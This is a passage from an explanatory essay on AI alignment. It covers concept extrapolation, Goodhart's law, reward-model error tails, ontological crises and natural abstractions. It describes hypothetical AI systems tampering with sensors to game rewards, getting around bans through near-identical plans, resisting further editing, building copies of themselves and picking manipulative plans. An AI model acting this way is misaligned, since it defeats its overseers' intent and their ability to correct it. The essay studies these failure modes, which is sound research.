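where Aᵢ measures how well the system could go on to pursue goal *i*, and the sum covers a range of goals. A system that seized a power station could pursue almost any goal better than before, so it would pay a large penalty. With some difficulty, Armstrong constructed a case in which a system avoids the penalty by building a second agent. The formula tracks what the first agent can do, but anyone worried about the system's power would count the second agent as well. The two measures agree until a system has a reason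 to separate them.

"Side effect" has a similar weakness. If a conveyor belt is carrying a plate of sushi towards a diner, a robot with some other task should leave the sushi alone so that the diner can eat it. If the belt is carrying a vase towards a drop, the robot should lift the vase off before it smashes. Eating and smashing both destroy an object that would otherwise have stayed intact. Armstrong doubts that a formula can distinguish the two cases without information about what sushi and vases mean to people.

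Armstrong also treats reward hacking as splintering. Designers might reward a system for lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors around the world. The readings follow the concentration until the system learns to tamper with the detectors. He suggests that the system should model each feature both as a fact about the world and as a reading. The two always agree in training. Once the system can foresee situations where they differ, it will find that its reward could naturally extend to either the actual concentration or the readings, and it can stop to ask which one its designers meant.

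The commenter who used the cats and dogs example preferred to avoid the problem by defining rewards only over sensor readings and commands to the machinery, which keep their meaning when the rest of the model changes. This keeps the reward from splintering, but it ties the reward to the sensor reading instead of the gas itself, which is the choice Armstrong was trying to prevent.

Moral words can splinter in the same way. Armstrong imagines Homer instructing an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. People in an honour culture would probably have called honour a single thing, but it covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and keeping to a code, which later societies separated. He expects the same to happen to happiness. Happy people today usually have friends, health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are, but a future technology might supply the pleasant feeling without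 the rest. Armstrong thinks there is no fact about which of these parts would then count as happiness, and that people will have to choose. He still considers some choices clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as examples of happiness.

### Generating extensions and choosing among them

Concept extrapolation has two stages. The system first generates the extensions of a concept that fit its training data, and then it chooses among them or combines them. Armstrong usually illustrates this with a system that has learned from videos of happy people. The reward functions "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit the data, but the second would lead a powerful system to fill the universe with recordings.

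If the system has both candidates, it can ask its developers which they meant, or it can pursue a cautious mixture such as

R = log R₁ + log R₂.

Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources to divide between making videos and making people happy, and each unit adds one point to the reward for the goal it is spent on. If the two rewards are simply added, spending everything on videos scores as well as an even split. If their logarithms are added instead, an even split scores about 7.8 and a 99-to-1 split scores about 4.6. The score falls without limit as spending on either goal approaches zero. Armstrong accepts that this mixture would produce a great many pointless videos, but it would also produce a great many happy people.

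The mixture only helps if R₁ is among the candidates. Armstrong told AXRP that getting a good candidate onto the list is harder than picking it out afterwards. He believes a system with a good model of the world would find R₁ without much trouble, because the videos fit "there are people out there who are sometimes happy" far better than they fit stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

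A system must also determine which features to separate. In a picture of one zero above another, every curve of either digit is a feature that a classifier could rely on. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled examples help narrow these down. If the system sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features, but no reason to separate the left and right halves of each. On this account, a system learns which distinctions matter partly from examples in which one feature appears without another. Later experiments on ambiguous training data, including the video game CoinRun, test the idea further.

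Features that never vary in training cause a different problem. If a system learned to tell happy people from sad ones without ever seeing a robot, nothing in its training rules out replacing the people with cheerful robots. Armstrong suggests penalising environments that are improbable under the training model, for instance with a term based on log Q(e). Applied strictly, this would rule out almost everything, since even the date will be new. Developers would have to list the features that are allowed to change, which again requires them to judge what matters.

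Armstrong would also have a system grow more cautious as its reward splinters further, and save its questions for when that happens. He complains that existing designs for cautious AI systems have a fixed level of caution and no good way to choose it. He says more feedback will help when people know the answer and the system does not, which corresponds to divergence between the system's concept and its users'. When people have not settled the answer themselves, asking is not enough, and the system needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity. He told AXRP that "ask the human" is a stopgap for current systems.

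The care-home case shows that caution also has a limit. The assistant might have learned three candidate meanings for "manipulate": changing a choice by saying something false, picking words for their effect on a choice, and speaking while knowing what effect the words will have. It can avoid the first by telling the truth, and perhaps the second by choosing its opening at random. It cannot avoid the third, whatever it says or leaves unsaid, so no option would satisfy all three. The assistant would have to reject a candidate, and caution gives it no basis for choosing which one.

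Another commenter, who liked the theory, was unsure what should happen after a system detects a split. An image classifier can show its developers the puzzling pictures. In a more advanced system, two very complicated abstract concepts may split from each other, and nobody knows how to turn that into a question a person could answer. The system could frame the question itself if it already wanted to find out what the person wanted, but then the check would not protect against a fault in that part of its motivation.

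### Is there always one right extension?

Filan asked Armstrong when concept extrapolation is possible. Armstrong answered that no theory guarantees success or rules it out, because human values have no hidden essence for a method to find or miss. He relied on precedents instead. The American founders did not intend to give women the vote when they wrote in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, yet he sees a fairly straight line from their words to the suffragettes. But "air" and "fire" in the ancient theory of the elements have no successor in modern physics, even though a stone still sinks in a pond as that theory predicted. The suffragette example is less reassuring than it looks, because the people who now call that extension of equality a success grew up with the extended concept.

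Some concepts have more than one successor. "Temperature" began with people feeling hot or cold. It now has one successor in physics, where it is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and another in the study of sensation. Armstrong told AXRP that physics usually provides a single clear successor, because the underlying laws are simple and the older concepts were approximations to them. He gave inertial mass as an example, although Field's two candidates suggest that it may not have a single successor. Value concepts were not built as approximations to anything. He thinks people have been able to extend human rights fairly easily because no other living species is close to the boundary of what counts as human. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, people would have had to decide which rights suited them.

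Filan's main objection concerned extensions that nobody would accept. The Bitcoin blockchain, a shared record of transactions, grows almost every day, so the world is constantly reaching a new state. Suppose a man has always wanted a high bank balance. His past behaviour fits both the hypothesis that he will go on wanting one and the hypothesis that he will switch to wanting a low one when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Cautious mixing cannot help once the blockchain reaches that length, because the two extensions then disagree completely about what he wants. If the system averages them, they cancel out to zero, and the system becomes indifferent to how much money he has.

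Armstrong replied that the cautious mixture was a placeholder and does not work for directly opposed values. He said that a real change of preference should leave traces, such as talk of cashing out by a certain date. He also argued that for every strange extension that reverses a value, there is an equally strange one that doubles it, so the two should tend to cancel out. Filan asked what in the program would make them equally likely. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction in science, where people also need prior assumptions about which patterns are plausible. He would base the assumptions on simplicity, on the fact that our other values don't suddenly reverse, and on what people say when asked whether they would want their values to reverse.

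This answer works for the blockchain, since nobody thinks its length matters. But Filan contrasted it with another new feature, a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. A system has to ignore the blockchain's length and treat the loss of consciousness as a disaster, and Armstrong agreed that people use their own judgement to tell the two apart. Programmers can build in some of that judgement, often without noticing. Someone who labels list articles as clickbait, for example, has already decided what is bad for readers. Such assumptions will rule out absurd extensions of a concept, but they don't settle which of the serious alternatives is right, such as whether to protect the care-home user's control over her choice or the quality of that choice.

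### Value generalisation

Armstrong has since turned the theory into a research programme on what he calls value generalisation. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) divides the task into three parts. A system first has to recognise that a case is new in a way that bears on human values. It must then identify the features it should use to decide. Finally, it must weigh those features, reach a decision and repeat the process to criticise that decision, with outside feedback where that helps.

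The first part answers Filan's objection in principle, because the system would disregard novelties like the length of the blockchain. But a system that can tell relevant novelty from irrelevant novelty already knows a good deal about what people care about, so the first part requires solving some of the problem that the other two are supposed to solve. Armstrong would presumably accept partial success, since a system that stopped in some of the dangerous cases would still be useful.

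Armstrong contrasts three ways of extending a concept. In naive generalisation, a system applies whatever it learned in training. For example, an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves from pictures taken in snow then labelled any animal on a pale background as a wolf. In guided generalisation, people monitor the system and correct it. In explicit generalisation, the system has its own mechanism for extending concepts, so human oversight is useful but no longer essential. Armstrong doubts that guided generalisation will develop into this ability, because people are supplying the judgements that the system failed to reach. He also thinks it would not be enough for a larger model to learn by itself what people would want, because a system may correctly identify which course people would think best and still not follow it.

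Armstrong argues that values need separate treatment because they have no empirical ground truth. A system can test its beliefs about the world by making predictions, and it can drop a concept that is no longer useful. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force. But a system with the goal of avoiding human suffering cannot discard "suffering" just because physics can be done without it. Even if the system now predicts the world in terms of atoms, something has to fill the concept's role in its goal. Doctors likewise kept using the concept of death after the biological theory behind it had failed. Armstrong argues that a system with unlimited observation and computing power could learn every empirical fact, but extending a value would still involve moral choices that observation does not settle.

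### The small pale fellow

Armstrong believes that today's language models are good at discussing concepts once someone has chosen the right ones, but poor at noticing when the description they have been given is wrong. He tested this on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, with a disguised version of an old story. Plato is supposed to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines human beings by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener says it would be wrong to exclude him.

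The model's answer favoured the second listener. It mentioned the resemblance to the story of Diogenes and said that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird, but it did not address the possibility that he was already holding one.

This anecdote rests on one reply to one prompt, and Armstrong reports no comparison with human readers. Many people would also take a "fellow" for a man. He admits that the wording was misleading but says that this was the point, since systems will encounter descriptions that mislead by accident or by design. A commenter objected that the test is weak evidence of how well the model generalises, because a person in Plato's audience would see the chicken, which gives far more information than a few words of text. Armstrong agreed that adding a system trained to describe scenes would solve this case. He expected the combination to fail somewhere else,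 although he could not say where, and gave the example of self-driving cars, which still need human oversight because they handle new situations unreliably.

He conceded that the evidence does not settle whether models will steadily improve or have a basic flaw, because developers keep fixing failures and new ones keep appearing. Another commenter thought that language models do generalise worse than people but that observers exaggerate the gap. Armstrong says that his programme does not depend on the answer. He thinks work on values becomes more urgent if models are about to generalise well about the world. By his own account, the programme does depend on a judgement that many different failures are one problem and worth attacking together. He gives few probabilities for its success and proposes to find out by trying.

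### A skill that also makes systems more capable

Armstrong himself raises the most serious objection to the programme. He expects work on extending values to also make AI systems better at extending their knowledge of the world, and so more powerful, while progress on capability will probably not help with values. To extend "smiling" to real happiness, for example, a system has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and people's reports about themselves, and how each of these could be changed. A mechanism that can do this for a human value could do it for any other goal. Armstrong says he will look for a version without this side effect but is not optimistic. A commenter thought the danger small because he did not expect Armstrong's work to add much capability, but that is reassuring only if the work has limited success.

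Armstrong proposes doing the research early, while systems are weak enough to control and modify. He also hopes to tie the two kinds of learning together in what he calls a pre-aligned AI, so that as the system learns more about human beings as objects in the world, it also gets a better idea of whom it should protect. A fraudster might tell such a system that his phishing emails were ordinary marketing. As it learned more, it would recognise that real people were losing money and refuse to go on, so to keep using it he would have to keep it ignorant and therefore weak. When a commenter asked how anyone would verify that the system's actions met its moral goals, Armstrong said that this would follow by construction, given a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implements it, though nobody has either yet.

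Armstrong argues that the results, which could be dangerous, would be safer with a company than with a university, because a company can keep them secret and choose who uses them. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He does not expect this to be enough, because investors want a return and he doubts that he could resist the pressure himself. So the board could also order the company to give up the dangerous work and make money from safer ideas it had set aside. But he says the board would have no real power if the staff were ready to leave and continue the research at a partner firm, and he cites OpenAI's experience as the precedent.

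## Why would greater capability make a rough concept fail?

A rough concept that works well in a weak AI system can fail in a stronger one, even if the concept stays the same. A more capable system searches harder among its possible plans, so it more often finds the few that its concept classifies differently from people's. It can also carry out plans that weaker systems could not, including some that nobody had in mind when learning the concept. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. For example, making a system search less hard does not settle how to classify a plan that the concept doesn't cover.

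### Why the best plan is often an odd one

The highest-scoring way to satisfy a description tends to be an extreme case that the people who wrote the description would find weird or would not count at all. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* discusses an example from Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, who proposed giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling humans. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles and not their size, and more faces fit if each is smaller. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

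This is worse than ordinary ambiguity because the system doesn't choose at random. If "smile" covers too many things, a system that picks the highest-scoring one will surprise its designers systematically, where a random choice might surprise them only now and then.

Designing a system to stop when it has done enough may not keep it from going too far. Yudkowsky considers an agent whose goal scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent gains nothing from extra water, but it can raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success doesn't need the copies, but it may still build them if some part of its planning favours that option for another reason, such as saving disk space. Yudkowsky argues that the problem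 is hard to fix with simple patches because many stages of an agent's thinking rank options and pick from the top, but he does not call it insoluble.

Carlsmith reports an even stronger claim by Yudkowsky, that people could not build a paperclip maximiser even if they tried. This is an imaginary AI system that makes as many paperclips as it can. Yudkowsky thought they would fail because the system's search would end at boundary cases that it counted as paperclips and they did not. The designers might tell it, "Ask us about each object, and make only the ones we say yes to." Its search would then lead to boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes", perhaps including a recording of a designer's voice. If Yudkowsky is right, choosing a plainer word does not help. But his claim is about a system that searches for the maximum, and it does not establish how fast the problem grows in one that searches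 less hard.

### One plan in a hundred

As a simple numerical example, suppose an AI system considers only plans that its own concept of manipulation allows. People would agree that 99 per cent of these plans are not manipulative, but would call the other 1 per cent, the disputed plans, manipulative. Each plan's payoff measures how well it serves the system's task. The payoffs of undisputed plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of disputed plans have the same spread but a mean of 2, because a salesman who is free to manipulate his customers usually sells more.

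| Plans the system compares | Chance that the best one is disputed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 6–7% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 90% |

The system's concept is equally accurate in every row. The results differ because a high payoff is itself evidence that a plan is disputed. For a plan with payoff *x*, the odds that it is disputed are

(0.01 × e^(−(*x*−2)²/2)) / (0.99 × e^(−*x*²/2)) = e^(2*x*−2) / 99.

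The odds that a plan is disputed are about 1 to 730 at a payoff of 0, even at 3.3, and about 11 to 1 at 4.5, which is typical of the best of 10,000 plans. A developer who checked a random sample of the system's plans would find it 99 per cent reliable, but could be badly wrong about the plans it carried out.

The result depends on the assumption that disputed plans score higher. If their scores had the same distribution as other plans' scores, the best of 10,000 plans would be disputed 1 per cent of the time, the same as a plan picked at random. Hard search therefore makes a concept fail only if it rewards whatever makes the disputed plans disputable.

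### Plans just outside a ban

When a concept serves as a ban, people have usually imposed the ban because the system was about to do what it forbids. The system chooses plans that score well, so the banned behaviour probably had a high score, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out. A very similar plan just outside the ban is likely to score nearly as well, and may be just as dangerous.

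Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a system built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When it becomes clever enough to think of giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it starts to research a new one. When they ban it from forcibly drugging people, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes capable enough to resist further editing, and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

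Three conditions must hold for a system to get around a ban on one plan by choosing a similar one. The system must choose plans for their results, so that the reasons for choosing the banned plan also apply to similar plans. There must be too many similar plans for anyone to list. And the programmers must lack an exact statement of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a rule against the centre square leaves no loophole, because a programmer can check the other eight squares. Firms, however, often respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies with it. Arbital therefore recommends restricting a system to categories of plan that people have approved, rather than allowing everything they haven't forbidden.

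One commenter agreed with most of this but drew a different conclusion. He thought nobody sensible would build a system to maximise one thing and then subtract penalties for bad ways of getting it, because that design looks doomed from the start. He took the argument as a reason to build something else, so he didn't expect the problem to arise in practice. The page's author replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced systems would, at some stage, maximise something over a large range of options. He expected them to, even if they were designed not to.

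### When errors have heavy tails

The tendency has a wider name, Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selecting by a faulty measure is worthless and when it still does some good. They write the measured reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Suppose a system accepts only outputs whose measured reward is at least *t*, and *t* rises. What happens to the average of V depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare.

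A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a single enormous value is not very surprising. If the error X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V among the accepted outputs falls back towards its average among all outputs, because nearly every huge score comes from a huge error. If X is still independent of V but has a light enough tail, and V has no upper limit, the average of V among the accepted outputs instead grows without bound.

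Kwa and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, itself trained on human ratings. Developers commonly penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained versions give to each output. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, limiting this distance does not necessarily limit the damage. The language model can give a probability of *c*/*t* to outputs with rewards above *t*, which adds roughly *c* to its average reward. As *t* increases, the gain remains but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

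The same work found no sign that this was happening. It tested two open reward models. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a language model, although its scores for random text were harder to interpret. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only strings with modest rewards. Using the best of them one time in a hundred would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, and the strings were so improbable that doing so would have greatly increased KL divergence. But both reward models were small, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The paper also warns that errors in practice are probably not independent of value, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

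Light tails do not solve the problem in the selection example, where every payoff is normally distributed. Suppose the 2 extra points that a disputed plan earns on average are an error, so that its true value is its payoff minus 2. The plan with the highest payoff out of 10,000 then has a true value of about 2.7 on average, against 0 for a random plan and nearly 3.9 for a system that could select by true value. The search still does a lot of good, as the light-tailed result predicts, even though the chosen plan is disputed nine times in ten. That is acceptable if a disputed plan is merely one whose benefits the system overrated, but not if the concept was supposed to stop the system from manipulating people, because a user it has manipulated may have a complaint even if the plan went well.

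### Humans in the service of ants

A system with more options can reach cases where a concept fails, even without searching hard for them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligent AI would follow our instructions, and asks whether we could give it sensible ones. Nobody can describe an option that humans could never think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with themselves. The humans must do what the ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it, and they record the results in short memoirs.

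In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals right beside the colonies in order to spear them at once, and are truly sad when an anteater eats some ants first. The ants would prefer to have no humans, but they could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain to them what an anteater farm is. In most stories about paperclips, the reader can see what the designers should have foreseen, but Conitzer thinks we might never learn what had gone wrong.

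The obvious precaution is to allow only actions that the ants would recognise. In another memoir, the humans have identified a deadly fungus, and they lead infected ants away from the colony. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal, because that is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. A different precaution is to let the humans do anything except alter the things ants care about most. The humans then fill other planets with laboratories to guard the ants against new diseases and meteorites. The ants must stay on Earth, because moving them or modifying an ant hill would violate the sacred concept of the Ant Hill, though they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

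In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would want to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would be very different creatures. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be relying mainly on its own idea of what is good for them.

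Only the anteater farms depend on a search for the highest score. The Council is conscientious and has no bad incentive, but it is stuck because, as Hart said of the toy car, nobody has settled the aim for circumstances nobody considered. In the selection example, new options would increase the share of plans on which the concepts disagree. If that share rose from 1 to 20 per cent, even a plan chosen at random would be disputed one time in five, and the best of only 100 would be disputed 98 per cent of the time. The calculation still assumes that people have a verdict on every plan, and they may have none on some of the Council's plans.

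Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete". The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Aligning such an AI really well would then require solving all of philosophy, or at least its well-posed problems. One of these is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding them, and we could leave more to it. If there are none, it has no such facts to guide it in cases our instructions don't cover. Conitzer admits that the claim is bold, and notes that computer scientists still look for methods that work reasonably well when they learn that a problem is complete for a hard class.

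Conitzer's argument applies only to AI that surpasses humans roughly as much as humans surpass ants. He lists several more modest kinds that alignment researchers may have in mind. AI might surpass people by so little that they could still follow its reasons with effort and help. It might be far superior only in some respects, such as speed or engineering, or it might imitate people very effectively without much understanding. It might not be superintelligent but still be able to build an AI that is. Or it might understand everything except what it is like to be human, so people would still have something to tell it. Conitzer finds it hard to believe that AI would surpass people only slightly, because humans appeared so recently and quantum physics already seems close to the limit of what they can grasp. He thinks a system with a few vastly superior abilities is more realistic, and he accepts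 that existing alignment methods may suit it.

How often a rough concept fails therefore depends largely on how many of a system's options people could understand if someone explained them. Unlike ants, which cannot discuss what a colony is for, people can argue about consent in cases they have never met, as they argued about what counts as death after the ventilator arrived. The memoirs show what to expect when explanation fails entirely, but not how often that will happen.

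### How strong does a concept need to be?

Carlsmith accepts that strong optimisation can break concepts, but he thinks alignment researchers have often asked too much of them. A concept only has to hold up under the pressure that a particular system will put on it at its actual level of capability, not under unlimited optimisation. He compares such a concept to an image classifier that is reliable enough for everyday use even though someone can fool it with a specially altered picture.

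The selection example supports him when the system compares few plans. A system that compares ten picks a disputed one less than 7 per cent of the time, which many tasks could tolerate. But this safety margin does not last as systems improve. A system whose concept matched ours on 99.9 per cent of plans would still pick a disputed one about 30 per cent of the time when choosing from 10,000, slightly more often than the original concept does with 100. The concept has to become more accurate roughly in step with the power of the search. Developers would also need to know how hard the system was searching, which is difficult if it finds good plans by insight and never lists the alternatives. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that even human evaluations of an AI system's work are safe under superhuman optimisation pressure.

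Another reply depends on how the system uses the concept. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith distinguishes a system that tries to bring about as much honesty as possible from one that refuses any action that would be a lie. The second system would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later. Because it isn't trying to maximise honesty, it has less reason to seek out strange cases of honesty.

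The distinction is real, but the selection example already uses the concept as a limit. The system discards the plans its concept forbids, without trying to score well on "not manipulation", and trouble arises because it then takes the most profitable plan left. Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers leaves out the step of picking the most profitable plan. He describes both tasks as identifying the options that qualify, whether pictures that contain cats or options that fit the instructions, and then choosing one. A system that chose at random among the permitted options would pick a disputed one 1 per cent of the time, however many it had, but most developers will want it to choose a good one.

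Carlsmith concedes much of this. People will want some AI systems to pursue goals such as making money over several years, and he counts the nearest unblocked strategy among the biggest problems for limiting such systems. A system that understood lying exactly as humans do might still find a harmful plan that involves no lies. He also thinks a ban should have only finite weight, since an absolute ban may let the slightest risk of breaking it dominate a system's decisions. A large enough gain could then outweigh the ban even where the concept was perfectly clear. He would therefore rely on other safeguards as well. If developers restrict what a system can do, it has fewer useful ways around the ban. A limit also works better where breaking it brings little gain. For example, an assistant that summarises a report has less to gain from manipulating the reader than one that sells insurance.

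His remaining reply is that the most dangerous acts, such as killing everyone, are easy to classify, so they should not be among the disputed plans. The 90 per cent in the example includes disagreements of every size, and most disagreements about a word like "honest" do no lasting harm. Suppose that one disputed plan in a thousand would be disastrous, and that disastrous plans serve the system's goal no better than other disputed ones. The best of 10,000 plans would then be disastrous a little less than one time in a thousand. This is far less alarming than 90 per cent, but a system that made a thousand such choices independently would still have a better than even chance of causing at least one disaster. The risk would be higher if disastrous plans served the goal better, as they might, since power over other people is useful for almost any goal.

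The reply is strongest for acts that people already know they want to forbid. The ants could have forbidden humans to kill them, but they would not have known to forbid farming anteaters. Carlsmith himself does not extend this reassurance to manipulation.

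## Will more capable systems keep human concepts at all?

The calculations about disputed plans assumed that the AI system's concept of manipulation matched people's on 99 per cent of plans. A much more capable system might have no such concept. As it learns, it may adopt a better picture of the world in which nothing corresponds to the word "manipulation", just as nothing in modern physics corresponds to the ancient elements of air and fire. An instruction that used the word would then no longer refer to anything the system recognises.

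### A corridor with an extra square

Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model, which may not mention them at all, so the agent cannot tell which states to prefer. The programmers may be unable to restate the goal, because they may not understand a model the agent learned for itself.

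De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal from the agent's old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The utility function U scores states of O₀, so he looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with a probability for each. The agent scores a new state by translating it with φ and then applying U. Armstrong's map q serves the same purpose, but de Blanc gives a procedure for finding the map.

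The procedure also looks for a map back, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict the result of an action *x*. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its situation into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. The two routes should nearly agree, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations:

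φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁.

Here T gives the probability of moving from one state to another when the agent takes action *x*, and A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The same should hold with the models swapped. A program measures the mismatches by KL divergence, adds them up, and adjusts the two maps to make the total small.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map, rounded, from ten runs of the program, with the resulting scores. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

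| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would go to the fourth square. That is right if the programmers wanted the agent next to the end of the corridor, but wrong if they wanted it at a light switch three squares from the left. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the programmers' reason for the goal cannot affect the translation.

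He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the two models are nearly the same. When an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, or from the everyday concept of persuasion to a detailed model of someone's brain, there may be several equally good maps from the old model to the new one, or none that preserves what mattered.

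### Robots, people and ghosts

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its world-model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of everyday objects such as coins, while the new model contains only particles. People have gone through changes of this size in how they understand the world without losing their goals, perhaps because they never fully switched to the new model.

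Dai thinks that people's goals also refer to everyday objects. In people's everyday model, the world contains oneself, other people and "dumb matter", and pain is like a label attached to a person. Nothing in physics looks like such a label, but people who learn physics don't rewrite their values in terms of particles. They keep the old model and use physics when they need a better prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts it would still work in a future with vast numbers of copies of one person, or with minds that merge until nobody can say where one ends.

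He also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists. Evolution put people's everyday model of the world together piecemeal, and people may find that every way of translating their values into a better model is arbitrary. Some of his readers saw no crisis. One said that learning about atoms had not made it difficult for him to eat apples. Another pointed out that the world produces a person's everyday model, so values stated in its terms already concern the world indirectly. That helps when the things people value still exist under the new description, as apples do.

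Describing a concept in more basic terms doesn't help when the thing it refers to turns out not to exist. If pain is real but not fundamental, some description of it in more basic terms should exist, but there is no such description of something unreal. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai thinks this change is mild, because taking the gods out of a model leaves oneself, other people and dumb matter where they were, though a commenter on his essay disagreed.

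*The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that human values are functions of variables in a person's own world-model, and that these variables may not correspond to anything in an AI system's model or in the physical world. For example, a woman might keep up her family's rituals so that the ghosts of her ancestors will be content. A system that tries to serve her values will find no ghosts to please. If she learned this, she might give up the rituals or keep them for the sake of her living relatives. She might also say that she still wants any ghosts there are to be content, but this wish would no longer give her anything to do. The system could try to predict her reaction, but she may not later endorse how she reacted in shock or grief.

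The reader who discussed belief in free will chose an example closer to manipulation. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will to fit, and some conclude that they have no free will. If manipulation means bypassing someone's free will, these people will disagree about whether it can happen at all. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, claims that manipulation does belong to a mistaken ontology, which would make it more like ghosts than apples.

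### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth is more hopeful about most concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he sets out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions if something such as evolution or training has selected them to do well in this world. It also holds that these are mostly the abstractions people already use, and that they mostly consist of the information about a thing that stays relevant far away from it.

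A water bottle contains a huge number of molecules, but six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it faces. Someone across the room can use those numbers but can learn almost nothing about how a particular molecule jiggles. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives a related account, using a gear as its example. Someone can learn the gear's rotation speed from any one of many patches of its metal, then use that speed to predict how the other patches will move.

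Wentworth's main result is called the telephone theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose each player mishears a yes-or-no message one time in a hundred. After 100 players the message is right about 57 per cent of the time, and after 500 it is practically no better than a coin toss. In a world where things directly affect only what is near them, noise destroys all the information that could matter at a great distance, except what passes along the chain with almost perfect accuracy. So little is left that different observers have few summaries to choose from.

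The hypothesis would also explain how children learn words. There are 2ⁿ possible images of *n* bits, and so 2^(2ⁿ) ways to divide them into those with apples and those without. A learner with no prior preference among these divisions would need about 2ⁿ examples, which is impossible even for a small picture, but a child needs only one or two. Wentworth infers that children already expect words to refer to certain kinds of things, and natural abstractions would be the obvious candidates.

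In his project update on testing the hypothesis, Wentworth describes information at a distance as more a property of the universe than of the observer. But other parts of his account allow that the observer may matter too. Filan imagined a house with two directional aerials, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the residents' heart rates, and Wentworth agreed that the abstractions differ with the direction one follows. Martín Soto later pressed him on whether they also depend on a person's goals, in a conversation published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024). If they do, two systems with different goals could summarise the same events differently without either being wrong.

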